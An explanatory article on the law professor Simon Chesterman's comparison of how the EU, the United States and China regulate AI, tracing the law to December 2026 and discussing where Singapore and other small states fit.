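# Simon Chesterman on how the EU, the United States and China regulate AI

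## Who is Simon Chesterman, and which laws is he comparing?

Simon Chesterman is a professor of law at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who writes about international law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Since 2021 he has compared how the European Union, the United States and China govern AI. The EU has a general statute, the AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The United States relies mainly on markets, presidential orders and companies' promises. In China the state steers the technology and has issued binding rules for one application after another. His comparison is spread across a book, several shorter pieces and an interview. The law changed while he was writing, so each of his statements needs a date.

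### Chesterman's posts and works

According to NUS Law's profile *Simon Chesterman*, he holds the David Marshall chair, serves as vice provost for educational innovation and was dean of the law faculty from 2012 to 2022. Earlier he worked for the International Crisis Group and for the UN's humanitarian office in Yugoslavia, and he wrote books on military intervention, state-building and surveillance. That background shows in his work on AI, much of which is about public authority, including who can enforce a rule and through which institution.

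For most of this period he was also senior director of AI governance at AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. He gave that title in his 2021 book and again in a January 2026 article. His NUS profile and Fudan University's biography *Simon Chesterman* (July 2026) list him as AI Governance and Policy Lead at the NUS AI Institute, so he seems to have changed posts during 2026. Both posts are in Singapore, and his work covers small states like it.

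His link to the United Nations is harder to document. The Org, an online staff directory, lists him as a principal researcher at the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, published in September 2024, does not list him among the body's members. But its passage on why AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons follows a 2023 essay of his almost word for word, which would be consistent with his having helped draft the report.

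Chesterman's comparison begins with *We, the Robots?* (2021), a book about how AI's speed, autonomy and opacity make it hard to regulate. He separates the practical problem of managing risk from the questions of whether machines should perform certain functions at all and whether public bodies keep their legitimacy when they hand decisions to algorithms. He argues that regulation needs active states, but that no state can regulate AI alone.

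Chesterman (2023) discusses the three powers most directly in *From Ethics to Law*, a working paper from May of that year that asks why, when and how governments should regulate AI. The paper became a chapter in Gunkel's *Handbook on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2024). Later in 2023, he wrote *The Tragedy of AI Governance* for the legal website Just Security, an essay on why so much discussion of governance had led to so little actual governance. He published a book chapter with the same title in January 2026.

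His fullest recent statement is *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on three books about technology and power. Chesterman (2025) circulated it as a working paper in May 2025, and the *American Journal of International Law* published it online in January 2026. In it he suggests that the divide between governments and companies may matter more than the rivalry between the United States, the EU and China.

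Chesterman's *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* (2025) is dated 23 April 2025, but it is a lightly edited version of the 2023 chapter. It still refers to "the draft AI Act", although the Act had entered into force eight months earlier, and its account of American policy stops before Donald Trump's second term. It therefore gives his view of the proposed Act rather than the final one. An interview he gave in August 2025 to APIEx (2025), a forum for expert witnesses, is a safer guide to his thinking that year.

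### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of Chesterman's comparison depends on timing, and he borrows an idea from David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 at Aston University in Birmingham. Collingridge argued that any new technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has become part of ordinary life, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

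Chesterman illustrates the bind with the motor car. In 1906, before cars were common, a Royal Commission studied the dangers they posed on Britain's roads and worried most about dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts to cut them meet economic and political resistance. The example is a good one because the commissioners inquired early and looked for harms, as cautious people recommend, but still missed the harm that would matter most.

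Chesterman writes that most of the ethical principles and research institutes devoted to AI are meant to predict and avert harms, which is the first half of the problem. He sees two difficulties. A country that restricts research may only push it abroad, as he thinks happened when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001 and its scientists fell behind. Rules aimed at near-term threats also soon go out of date, because technology can change exponentially while law changes in small steps. Drafters respond by writing broad, technology-neutral principles, which last longer but may be too vague to settle a particular case.

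Collingridge put more hope in tackling the second half of his dilemma, by keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible so that a society can correct them later. Chesterman finds this promising but hard, because the correction may come too late. He then weighs two policies for the time before the harms are known.

The precautionary principle holds that if an activity could do serious harm and the science is uncertain, people should take precautions first or not proceed. Chesterman applies it more narrowly than most. He argues that it does not apply to driverless cars, because everyone understands what a crash is and regulators can compare the cars with human drivers. Of the usual AI examples, he accepts only a general AI that turns on its makers, where both the nature and the probability of the risk are uncertain.

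The alternative is "masterly inactivity", which means watching closely and holding back. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan. Chesterman distinguishes it from neglect, because a government can help industry write standards or fund research while it waits. But judges continue to decide disputes over contracts, sentencing software and intellectual property, and so make law after the fact from whichever cases reach them. He concludes that inactivity can give a government time to develop a strategy but cannot replace one.

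Collingridge's dilemma leaves open when a legislature should act, and the EU, the United States and China have chosen different times and different instruments. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, follows the three up to early 2026 and finds that they all aim to balance innovation against risk but have no common model.

### The European Union

Chesterman calls the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, an omnibus law, meaning a single statute that covers AI across nearly all sectors. The European Commission sorts AI systems under the Act into four levels of risk.

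The Act's top level covers uses that it bans outright, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk systems, which include stand-alone software used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under the third level's transparency duties, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated content. All other systems, which make up most AI, carry almost no new duties.

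A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the large systems that can do many kinds of tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT. Their providers must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

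The Commission enforces this chapter itself, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the rest.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the timetable in July 2026. Here "omnibus" means a package that simplifies several laws at once, which is not how Chesterman uses the word. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

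| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
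| Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the part of the Act that gives "risk-based regulation" most of its substance does not yet bind anyone. The National Law Review nonetheless warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause, and the unchanged rows of the table support this warning. The amendment also tightens some rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new prohibited categories and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The new prohibitions cover "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and the Commission has confirmed that they began to apply this December.

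### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI, though it has legislated on narrow issues, such as the publication of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Federal policy has therefore relied largely on executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies that a later president can revoke without Congress's approval.

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the most ambitious of these. It used a statute on defence production to make developers of the largest models (trained with more than 10^26 operations) report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and it told dozens of agencies to work on standards and guidance. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, so the reporting duty lasted under fifteen months. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Chesterman describes Biden's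 order as an attempt to get round legislative deadlock. Its revocation shows how easily a new president can undo rules made this way.

Trump's own orders have had different aims. The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot strike down a state statute, so those laws stand until a court or Congress sets them aside. A June 2026 order provides for voluntary testing of models before release.

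The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 also relies on voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies are regulating themselves on a government timetable that no statute enforces.

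Binding rules for the largest developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires these developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to a state office. It also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar design. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes both states as close to the Biden-era approach and their conflict with Washington as unresolved.

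CERRE also questions the usual description of American policy as market-driven. In its view, the federal government has moved since 2025 from that approach towards asserting state influence over the whole chain of AI technology, to compete with China. Light regulation can coexist with heavy state involvement, but the word "market" describes only the light regulation.

Congress may still regulate the most advanced AI models. In early December 2026, "The strongest AI bills yet", published in Transformer, described three major proposals for doing so, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

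### China

China has built its AI law from separate rules, most of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) with other ministries. In a 2017 plan that Chesterman cites, the State Council forecast an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. Four sets of rules that took effect between 2022 and 2025 form the core of what followed.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect first, on 1 March 2022. They cover software that ranks news, videos, products and search results. Companies must tell users when they use it and let them switch off personal recommendations. They may not use it to unfairly charge customers different prices, and platforms that assign work to delivery riders and drivers must protect those workers' rights. A provider whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm with the authorities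 and undergo a security assessment.

Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI has generated or altered, took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must verify their users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent. The rules also forbid using the technology to make or spread fake news.

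The Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Providers must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent where they use personal information, and take steps against discrimination. They must also keep out content that the state prohibits and uphold "core socialist values". The Measures thus combine consumer protection of a kind familiar in Europe with political control of speech. Here too, services that can influence public opinion must register and undergo a security assessment.

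China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video where the public could be misled, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when content is, or appears to be, AI-made. The EU's comparable duty on providers to mark AI-generated content began fifteen months later.

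## How does Chesterman explain and judge the three approaches?

Chesterman traces the differences between the three powers to what each wants regulation to protect. His 2023 working paper, *From Ethics to Law*, starts with the reasons a government might regulate AI. Regulation can correct market failures, for instance where buyers know too little about a product or the product harms bystanders. It can defend rights even when that is less efficient, which is why the law forbids racial discrimination that a firm might find efficient. It can also keep certain public decisions with officials who are accountable for them. But regulation can also hinder innovation and impose needless burdens. Chesterman expects political communities to weigh these considerations differently, and he uses the three powers as examples.

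### Markets, rights and sovereignty

Chesterman says the United States has mostly left AI to the market, with light rules for particular sectors and room for the 50 states to experiment. As evidence, he cites a 2016 report in which the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice. The council wanted to soften rules that threatened to raise costs or slow innovation, as long as safety and fair markets did not suffer. The report dates from the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, so the preference for light rules is not limited to Republicans.

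The EU puts human rights first, including in its thinking about AI. European states made privacy a right after the Second World War. The EU built on that right with a data protection directive in 1995 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, which also covers automated processing of personal data. Chesterman briefly noted "occasional murmurings" that this focus on rights made Europe less competitive.

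China gives the state a strong role and shows less concern for markets or human rights. Chesterman thinks its main motive is sovereignty. In data protection, that means making firms keep personal data where the Chinese authorities can reach it. In AI, it has meant national planning. The government named AI a development goal in 2006 and a national priority in 2016, and in 2017 it set a goal of major breakthroughs by 2025.

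Chesterman remarks in both the 2023 paper and its 2025 reprint that AI regulation appears to track data protection law in many jurisdictions. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, only laws for particular interests such as children's privacy and financial institutions, and it regulates AI the same way. The EU has one general law for data protection and another for AI. China fits the pattern less well, because it has had a general Personal Information Protection Law since November 2021 but still regulates AI one type of service at a time. Its data law is a better guide to the motive behind its AI rules than to their form. Three cases are also too few to show whether data law shaped AI law or the same political habits produced both.

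In 2021 and 2022 China adopted laws whose norms closely followed principles also found in Europe, roughly as the 2017 plan had forecast. Many observers had doubted that Beijing would regulate AI, because its relaxed attitude to personal data seemed to give Chinese firms an advantage. Chesterman's best-known conclusion, which he infers from this, is that the question about an emerging technology is when to regulate it, not whether.

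One government's forecast is weak support for that claim. The same paper describes the demand for new AI rules as often overstated, so the claim is not a call for many new laws, though it is easy to misread as one. Existing law on product liability, discrimination and privacy already covers much of what is in the ethical guidelines, so "when" applies mainly to the gaps in that law. Ten years after the 2016 report, Congress has passed no general AI law, so the claim holds for the United States only if one counts states such as California and New York.

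### Four forms of law and three classes of problem

In his Just Security essay, Chesterman offers four ways to fill the gaps. A legislature can extend data protection law to automated decisions, as the EU did at first. It can regulate one sector at a time, such as self-driving cars, financial technology or medical devices, which in 2023 he thought was the approach most likely to be widely adopted. It can pass an omnibus law. Or it can control the hardware, because inspectors can examine chips much as they examine laboratories that handle dangerous substances. His main example of hardware control is the American export regime that limits China's access to advanced chips. That regime aims to hold back a rival, so it provides little evidence of how well hardware controls would work as a domestic safety measure.

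In the working paper, Chesterman sorts AI problems into three classes, based on the distinction between risk, morality and legitimacy in his 2021 book. Most private uses of AI raise risks that a regulator can manage by weighing costs against benefits. For these, he would adapt existing liability law, require insurance, and use "sandboxes", in which firms test products on real customers under lighter rules and close supervision. Britain pioneered sandboxes for financial technology in 2016.

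Chesterman argues that other uses call for red lines. His clearest candidate is a ban on AI deciding to use lethal force, though he admits that the boundary is not always clear. If a machine has found the target and proposed the attack, human approval may be a formality, since people tend to accept the default. He therefore wants the human who approves to know that they will be personally accountable for the decision.

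The remaining class covers decisions that officials must not hand over to machines. Chesterman cites the automated programs meant to detect benefit fraud in Australia and the Netherlands, and Britain's university admissions fiasco during the pandemic. He does not want to ban government algorithms. In his view, a public decision is legitimate because citizens can hold someone to account for it, not because it is correct. He thinks citizens should be able to challenge such decisions politically as well as in court.

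Chesterman never sorts the three powers by both schemes. In the table, "his" marks a placement he makes in the 2023 paper or essay, and "inferred" marks one based on the law of December 2026.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended data protection | GDPR (his) | No general federal privacy law to extend (his) | Consent rules for personal data in AI services (inferred) |
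| Sectoral rules | Product rules, such as those for medical devices, alongside the AI Act (inferred) | Main federal approach (his) | Nearest fit: separate rules for each type of service (inferred) |
| Omnibus law | AI Act (his) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Control of hardware | None; the Act uses computing only to identify powerful models (inferred) | Chip export controls (his) | None in the core AI rules (inferred) |
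| Risks to manage | Duties for high-risk systems, now postponed (inferred) | Liability law and state transparency laws (inferred) | Security assessments and labels (inferred) |
| Red lines | Bans on social scoring and manipulation (his) | Ban on publishing intimate images without consent (inferred) | Content that the state prohibits (inferred) |
| Decisions officials may not hand over | Limits on live biometric identification in public places (his) | City bans on police facial recognition (his) | Far fewer limits on facial recognition (his) |

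China fits only loosely among the sectoral systems because its rules target technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, that are used across industries. The last row matters most for Chesterman's argument because he describes limits on what officials may delegate as both necessary and possible. The AI Act's requirement of human oversight in law enforcement would help limit such delegation, but it is one of the postponed high-risk duties.

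### His verdicts and the law of 2026

In 2023 Chesterman called the draft AI Act one of the most ambitious attempts to regulate the field. It defined AI broadly and covered every sector except the military. Critics objected that the draft reached too many technologies and that some of its central bans were vague, leaving it unclear whether a social media feed counted as "manipulative". Chesterman reports these objections in his paper without adopting them. His own reservation is milder. He remarks in passing in the Just Security essay that omnibus laws bring complications.

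Chesterman also suggested in 2023 that the ban on social scoring was at least partly a critique of China's social credit system. The version that the Chinese news group Caixin published under his name on 19 April 2025 still mentions the ban but omits that remark without explanation. A Chinese publisher might have had reasons to want the cut, but the article kept other unflattering passages, including the one about China's lesser concern for human rights. The ban has also become harder to read as a comment on a foreign government, because the 2021 draft covered social scoring only by or for public authorities, whereas the final Act covers private companies as well.

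The EU's delays are a bigger problem for his account. In the Just Security essay he grouped the EU with China as powers large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. Yet in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Technical standards were late, and the Commission had presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive. The murmurings of 2023 have since led to a change in the law, though his description still fits the bans and the rules for general-purpose models.

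Chesterman judges the United States more harshly. He wrote in May 2025 that Trump had rolled back even the "thin gruel" of Biden's executive order. The phrase is fair about the order's powers, since the order let no agency stop a dangerous model. But it did require developers to report their safety tests, which is more than any federal rule on frontier models has done since. In the January 2026 version, Chesterman added that the American retreat had mainly slowed serious governance of AI and given technology companies more leverage.

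Chesterman's 2023 judgement that Washington acts decisively only when it sees an arms race has held up well. It fits the chip controls and CERRE's account of growing federal involvement in the industry. It does not cover the states, whose freedom to experiment he treated as part of the American model. Since December 2025 the federal government has been trying to curb that freedom.

Chesterman distrusts industry self-restraint because companies have every incentive to build more powerful models with few guardrails. He suspects that the largest companies ask for regulation partly because they hope for friendly rules that raise their competitors' costs. His example in *Silicon Sovereigns* is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and later adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned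 within days and the board was replaced.

The United States turned to voluntary testing in June 2026 and to an accord with the companies in September. Both rely on the restraint that Chesterman doubts. His 2023 paper allows a more charitable reading. It cites a proposal by the legal scholar Tim Wu that regulators of fast-changing industries issue "threats", meaning informal requests backed by the prospect of formal rules. The accord could work like that if the companies expected Congress to act, but Congress has not yet passed any of the main bills.

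Chesterman's view of China is mixed. In the Just Security essay, he described its record as "episodic intervention". That description fits the campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2023, but it fits the rule-making less well, because China introduced its four main sets of binding rules at fairly regular intervals between 2022 and 2025. He also observed that the rules of 2021 and 2022 resembled European principles. This is true for consent, labelling and discrimination, but European law has no counterpart to the political control of speech in the 2023 measures on generative AI.

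Chesterman credits China alone with successfully breaking up its technology companies, in a purge that erased trillions of dollars of share value and split Alibaba into six. American agencies have sued several large firms, and the EU has imposed extra duties on the biggest platforms, but he doubts that either would accept such costs. "Broken up" overstates what happened to Alibaba, though Beijing certainly humbled its technology companies. Alibaba announced the six-way division itself in March 2023 and remained the parent company of all six units, and that November it cancelled the planned spin-off of its cloud business.

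### The fear of driving innovation elsewhere

Chesterman argued in 2023 that most governments hold back from regulating AI because they worry more about doing too much than too little, since strict rules might send research and investment abroad. In 2025 he repeated the claim for states outside the EU, but the EU's delays suggest that it shares this worry.

His evidence for the claim is fairly thin. The 2025 essay cites his own earlier chapter, where the main historical case is the American limit on stem cell research in 2001. That measure restricted federal funding but left private research legal, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government regulates a privately funded industry. California is some evidence against the claim, because it is home to several leading developers and has regulated them anyway. However, its disclosure duties are light, so they do not show what heavy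 regulation would do.

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, argues that the fear is often mistaken. He challenges the common view that the United States should not regulate AI unless China does too. Nobody says this about air pollution from power plants, because most of the harm is domestic and a country gains by reducing it whatever others do. Climate change is a harder case because emissions cross borders, but he argues that a country that cuts its emissions still gets cleaner air and somewhat less warming, and may prompt others to follow.

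Sunstein points out that AI companies are already subject to American law on fraud, libel and antitrust, and it would be odd to suspend that law until Beijing had an equivalent. He would support a new AI commission that went somewhat further, for example on cybersecurity, but only if it targeted serious domestic risks, avoided stifling desirable innovation and did not endanger American interests. He admits that a rule meant to stop AI-driven cyberattacks might also hold back the AI that defends against them.

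Matt Reardon, a reader, objected in a comment on the post that the present debate is mostly about another kind of rule. If AI development is winner-take-all beyond some threshold and also carries a small chance of ruin for everyone, the rules that would guard against ruin could also make those who adopt them lose the race. The climate comparison, with its marginal costs and benefits, helps much less with such rules.

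Chesterman's classes of problem show where each argument applies. Sunstein's argument is strong for risks to manage, where the victims are mostly at home and liability law already deals with much of the harm. It also covers decisions that officials may not hand over to algorithms, because a government that limits its own use of them gives up little to foreign competitors. It is weakest for red lines around the most dangerous research, where Chesterman had already written that a ban by one country would be ineffective without a treaty and a body to administer it. The two disagree less than they first appear to, since Chesterman describes a fear that governments have and Sunstein shows that they could safely ignore it for a large share of AI law.

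### Bradford's empires and the public-private divide

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, built her book *Digital Empires* (2023) around the same three-way contrast that Chesterman draws. She describes a market-driven United States, a rights-driven EU and a state-driven China competing to shape the rules for technology. Chesterman replied in May 2025 that her book suits its geopolitical moment, but that the split between governments and companies may matter more than any split between regions.

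Chesterman differs from Bradford partly in emphasis. She describes two struggles, a "horizontal" one between the three powers and a "vertical" one between governments and their own technology companies, and he ranks the vertical one first. His short account of her book covers only the horizontal struggle.

Most of his evidence concerns who does the research. According to figures in the Just Security essay, academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models. The US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70% of new PhDs in AI were going to industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. These figures show that governments no longer lead the research, but not that they cannot regulate it, since most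 regulated industries do their own research.

Chesterman bases that further step on the weakness of public authorities, whose lawyers he describes as hopelessly outmatched in antitrust and intellectual property cases. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, adds a subtler mechanism, in which providers increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured. Where that happens, a company can comply fully with the law after deciding for itself much of what the law requires.

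Chesterman has grown more certain of this point. He had earlier qualified it with "may", but in July 2026 he and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called AI governance "primarily a public-private problem" for all states, whatever their alignment, in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). Both had worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. Chesterman was its principal researcher when it drafted its final report, according to a disclosure in the 2025 working paper. He and Hall accept that voluntary commitments have a role but deny that these commitments can replace public authority.

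Chesterman's claim about "all states" goes too far, because the balance of power between government and companies differs a good deal among the three. In a footnote, he concedes that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own hold on power, though he thinks they mostly do so by outsourcing work such as surveillance. His account of the Chinese purge also fits poorly with the general claim, since a state that could inflict such losses on its largest companies was hardly the weaker party. In the EU, the balance depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to use its new power to order a general-purpose model off the market. The United States supports his claim best, because the largest developers there write their own safety plans and hire their own auditors, and the federal government has asked them to promise to do so.

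## Where does he place Singapore and other small states?

Chesterman has published only brief remarks on where small states fit among the three powers, mainly one sentence in his 2023 Just Security essay. He observes that most governments have limited themselves to nudges, inaction or soft norms (also called soft law), which are guidelines that a state issues but does not enforce as binding law. He calls this restraint rational for smaller jurisdictions, which are "necessarily rule-takers rather than rule-makers". A rule-taker adapts to rules made by larger powers because it cannot set them itself.

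The sentence describes Singapore's approach well, though it does not name the country. Chesterman was then working for AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, so he was defending a policy close to the government's own.

### The case for waiting

Chesterman does not give the full argument, but readers can piece together most of its steps from the rest of the essay. Developers build models for the world market, and a state with few customers offers too little business to make them change a model. If that state imposes costly rules anyway, developers can keep the product out or invest elsewhere, which is the loss he says most governments fear. Early rules may also target the wrong harm, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. A large power can correct such a mistake and still have the companies there, but a small state may already have lost them. A small state therefore risks less by watching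 which foreign rules work and copying those.

This reasoning is strongest for rules about how companies build models and much weaker for rules about how a local bank, hospital or employer uses them, because those organisations cannot easily leave.

A government can also block a product. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, after finding that people were using it to make sexual deepfakes without consent. According to a report from Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS, 2026), Indonesia restored access only after X committed to safeguards, and kept the service under supervision. Malaysia, a far smaller country, blocked Grok too. Neither country builds frontier models, so "necessarily" is too strong. But meeting the demand probably cost X little, and a block might not have worked if it had cost a lot.

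### Masterly inactivity and sandboxes

Chesterman recommends only some kinds of waiting. His 2023 working paper contrasts governments that passively let events play out with those that practise "masterly inactivity", monitoring a new market and dealing with its firms to buy time for a strategy.

As Chesterman warned, judges continue to make law in the meantime. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked to what the programmer had known and upheld the contracts.

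Regulators can learn more deliberately through regulatory sandboxes, which Chesterman recommends when they could weigh costs against benefits but the risks are still hard to determine. The name comes from computer science, where a sandbox isolates a program to limit the damage its faults can do. He thinks the method suits online AI systems particularly well. Firms in a regulatory sandbox face less risk of enforcement action, but they do not get the legal immunity that the scholar Ryan Calo once thought essential for robotics research.

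The evidence for sandboxes is weaker than their popularity suggests. Chesterman repeats the view that Britain's gave London a head start in financial technology, and cites a 2019 article by the law professor Hilary Allen. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a decade after the British launch, Allen found little evidence on whether combining relaxed rules with guidance is good policy. The available studies suggest that participating firms benefit, but do not show whether anyone else does or how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly. The EU's AI Act still requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, treats their promise of both innovation and safety as unproven.

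Chesterman's example from Singapore is an early 2017 law that made it a criminal offence to interfere with trials of driverless cars. He calls such laws "anodyne" and regards them as part of managing the technology's risks, though he mentions them while asking whether people will one day need laws to protect machines from humans. At the same time, Singapore was relaxing road rules for the companies running the trials.

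### Singapore's instruments in 2026

Singapore has no general AI law. It has voluntary frameworks written for AI, and its binding laws mostly apply to AI only because they regulate activities in which people use it.

| Instrument | Date | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework | 2019, revised 2020 | Advises organisations on using AI responsibly | Voluntary |
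| AI Verify | 2022 | Provides a testing framework and software toolkit | Voluntary |
| Model Framework for Generative AI | 2024 | Gives guidelines on accountability and transparency | Voluntary |
| Model Framework for Agentic AI | January 2026 | Advises human review before an AI agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions | Voluntary |
| Personal Data Protection Act | 2012 | Governs organisations' use of personal data, including in AI | Binding |
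| Offence of interfering with driverless-car trials | 2017 | Protects the trials from the public | Binding |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | 2023 | Lets police disrupt online crime, including AI-enabled scams | Binding |
| Election advertising amendment | 2024 | Prohibits deceptive digital manipulation of candidates' words or actions during elections | Binding |
| Workplace Fairness Act | 2025 | Requires fair employment practices, including from employers that use AI | Still to take effect in July 2026 |

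Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 7 July that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry also relies on guidelines for particular sectors. The financial regulator has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, and the health ministry has updated its own for healthcare. Firms may not have to comply with such guidelines at first, but their experience gives regulators feedback for later policy. This approach is close to what Chesterman means by masterly inactivity, though MDDI does not use the term.

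### Which of the three powers does Singapore resemble?

Chesterman does not assign Singapore to any of the three models. In his 2021 book, he describes it as a state that has long presented itself as a "rule of law hub" to attract investment. He notes that its government explicitly set out to use AI regulation to encourage innovation, as it had with data protection. His 2023 paper lists Singapore's Model Framework among the "softer norms" issued by governments, alongside documents from Australia, New Zealand and China.

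His remarks in July 2024 were more about competing in AI than regulating it. Lim (2024), in *Can the rest of the world catch up...?*, reports that he told a Fortune conference Singapore could never match the two powers in scale and should compete on quality. He compared AI to electricity, saying that not everyone needs to be an electrician, but people need to know how to build tools that use it. On that view, a small state can do well by applying technology that others invent, which fits his picture of a state that also applies other people's rules.

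Judging by the law in 2026, Singapore's approach seems closest in form to that of the United States, though this inference is not Chesterman's. Singapore has no omnibus AI law, relies on general statutes and sectoral guidance, and leaves companies much discretion. The reasons differ, because Congress has often been deadlocked, while Singapore's government has a secure majority and could pass an AI law if it wanted one.

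The state's role in the economy looks more like China's. ISAS describes a strategy of public investment and close coordination with industry, with AI funded from a national research plan worth S$37 billion (about US$29 billion) for 2026 to 2030. Singapore has also legislated quickly against particular kinds of content, such as election deepfakes. Like the EU, it has a general data protection statute, and it shares many of the EU's ethical principles but not its preference for turning them into a general AI law. Chesterman observes that AI rules tend to track data protection law. Singapore's AI rules follow its data protection law in motive, which was economic in both fields, but not in form.

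### Broker, certifier or rule-taker?

Several writers think Singapore has more influence than "rule-taker" implies. GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way forward* presents Singapore as a neutral broker that has avoided both the great powers' monopolistic strategies and the EU's rigid rules. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise sees small states gaining influence as "honest brokers" (2025). It cites the AI Playbook for Small States, a collection of national strategies that Singapore launched with Rwanda.

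Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* also presents a technical version of the argument, which it calls "sovereignty-by-assurance", in which a state keeps control by making safety measurable. Regulators find out which tests work before they make anything compulsory, and firms can design for a known test instead of guessing what the law will require. The company that deploys a system in Singapore remains accountable even if the system runs on foreign infrastructure.

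Singapore has put some of this into practice. In April 2026 two of its agencies proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). In October it announced a testing guide for AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported. If other countries adopt its methods, Singapore will have helped decide how the world measures AI safety. But authorities in larger markets will mostly decide what test result a product needs before a company may sell it.

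The evidence of Singapore's influence is stronger in Southeast Asia, where it has been a rule-maker, though only of voluntary rules. In 2024 the regional association, ASEAN, published a guide to AI governance that closely follows the structure of Singapore's Model Framework, and in 2025 it expanded the guide to cover generative AI.

The Tech for Good Institute accepts Chesterman's starting point, conceding that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models through its own statutes alone. Events in November 2026 supported him more directly. A new American rule requires companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for US licences for advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Singapore responded by studying the rule and seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.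 Washington sets the terms of that access, though a reputation for reliable testing may help Singapore obtain it.

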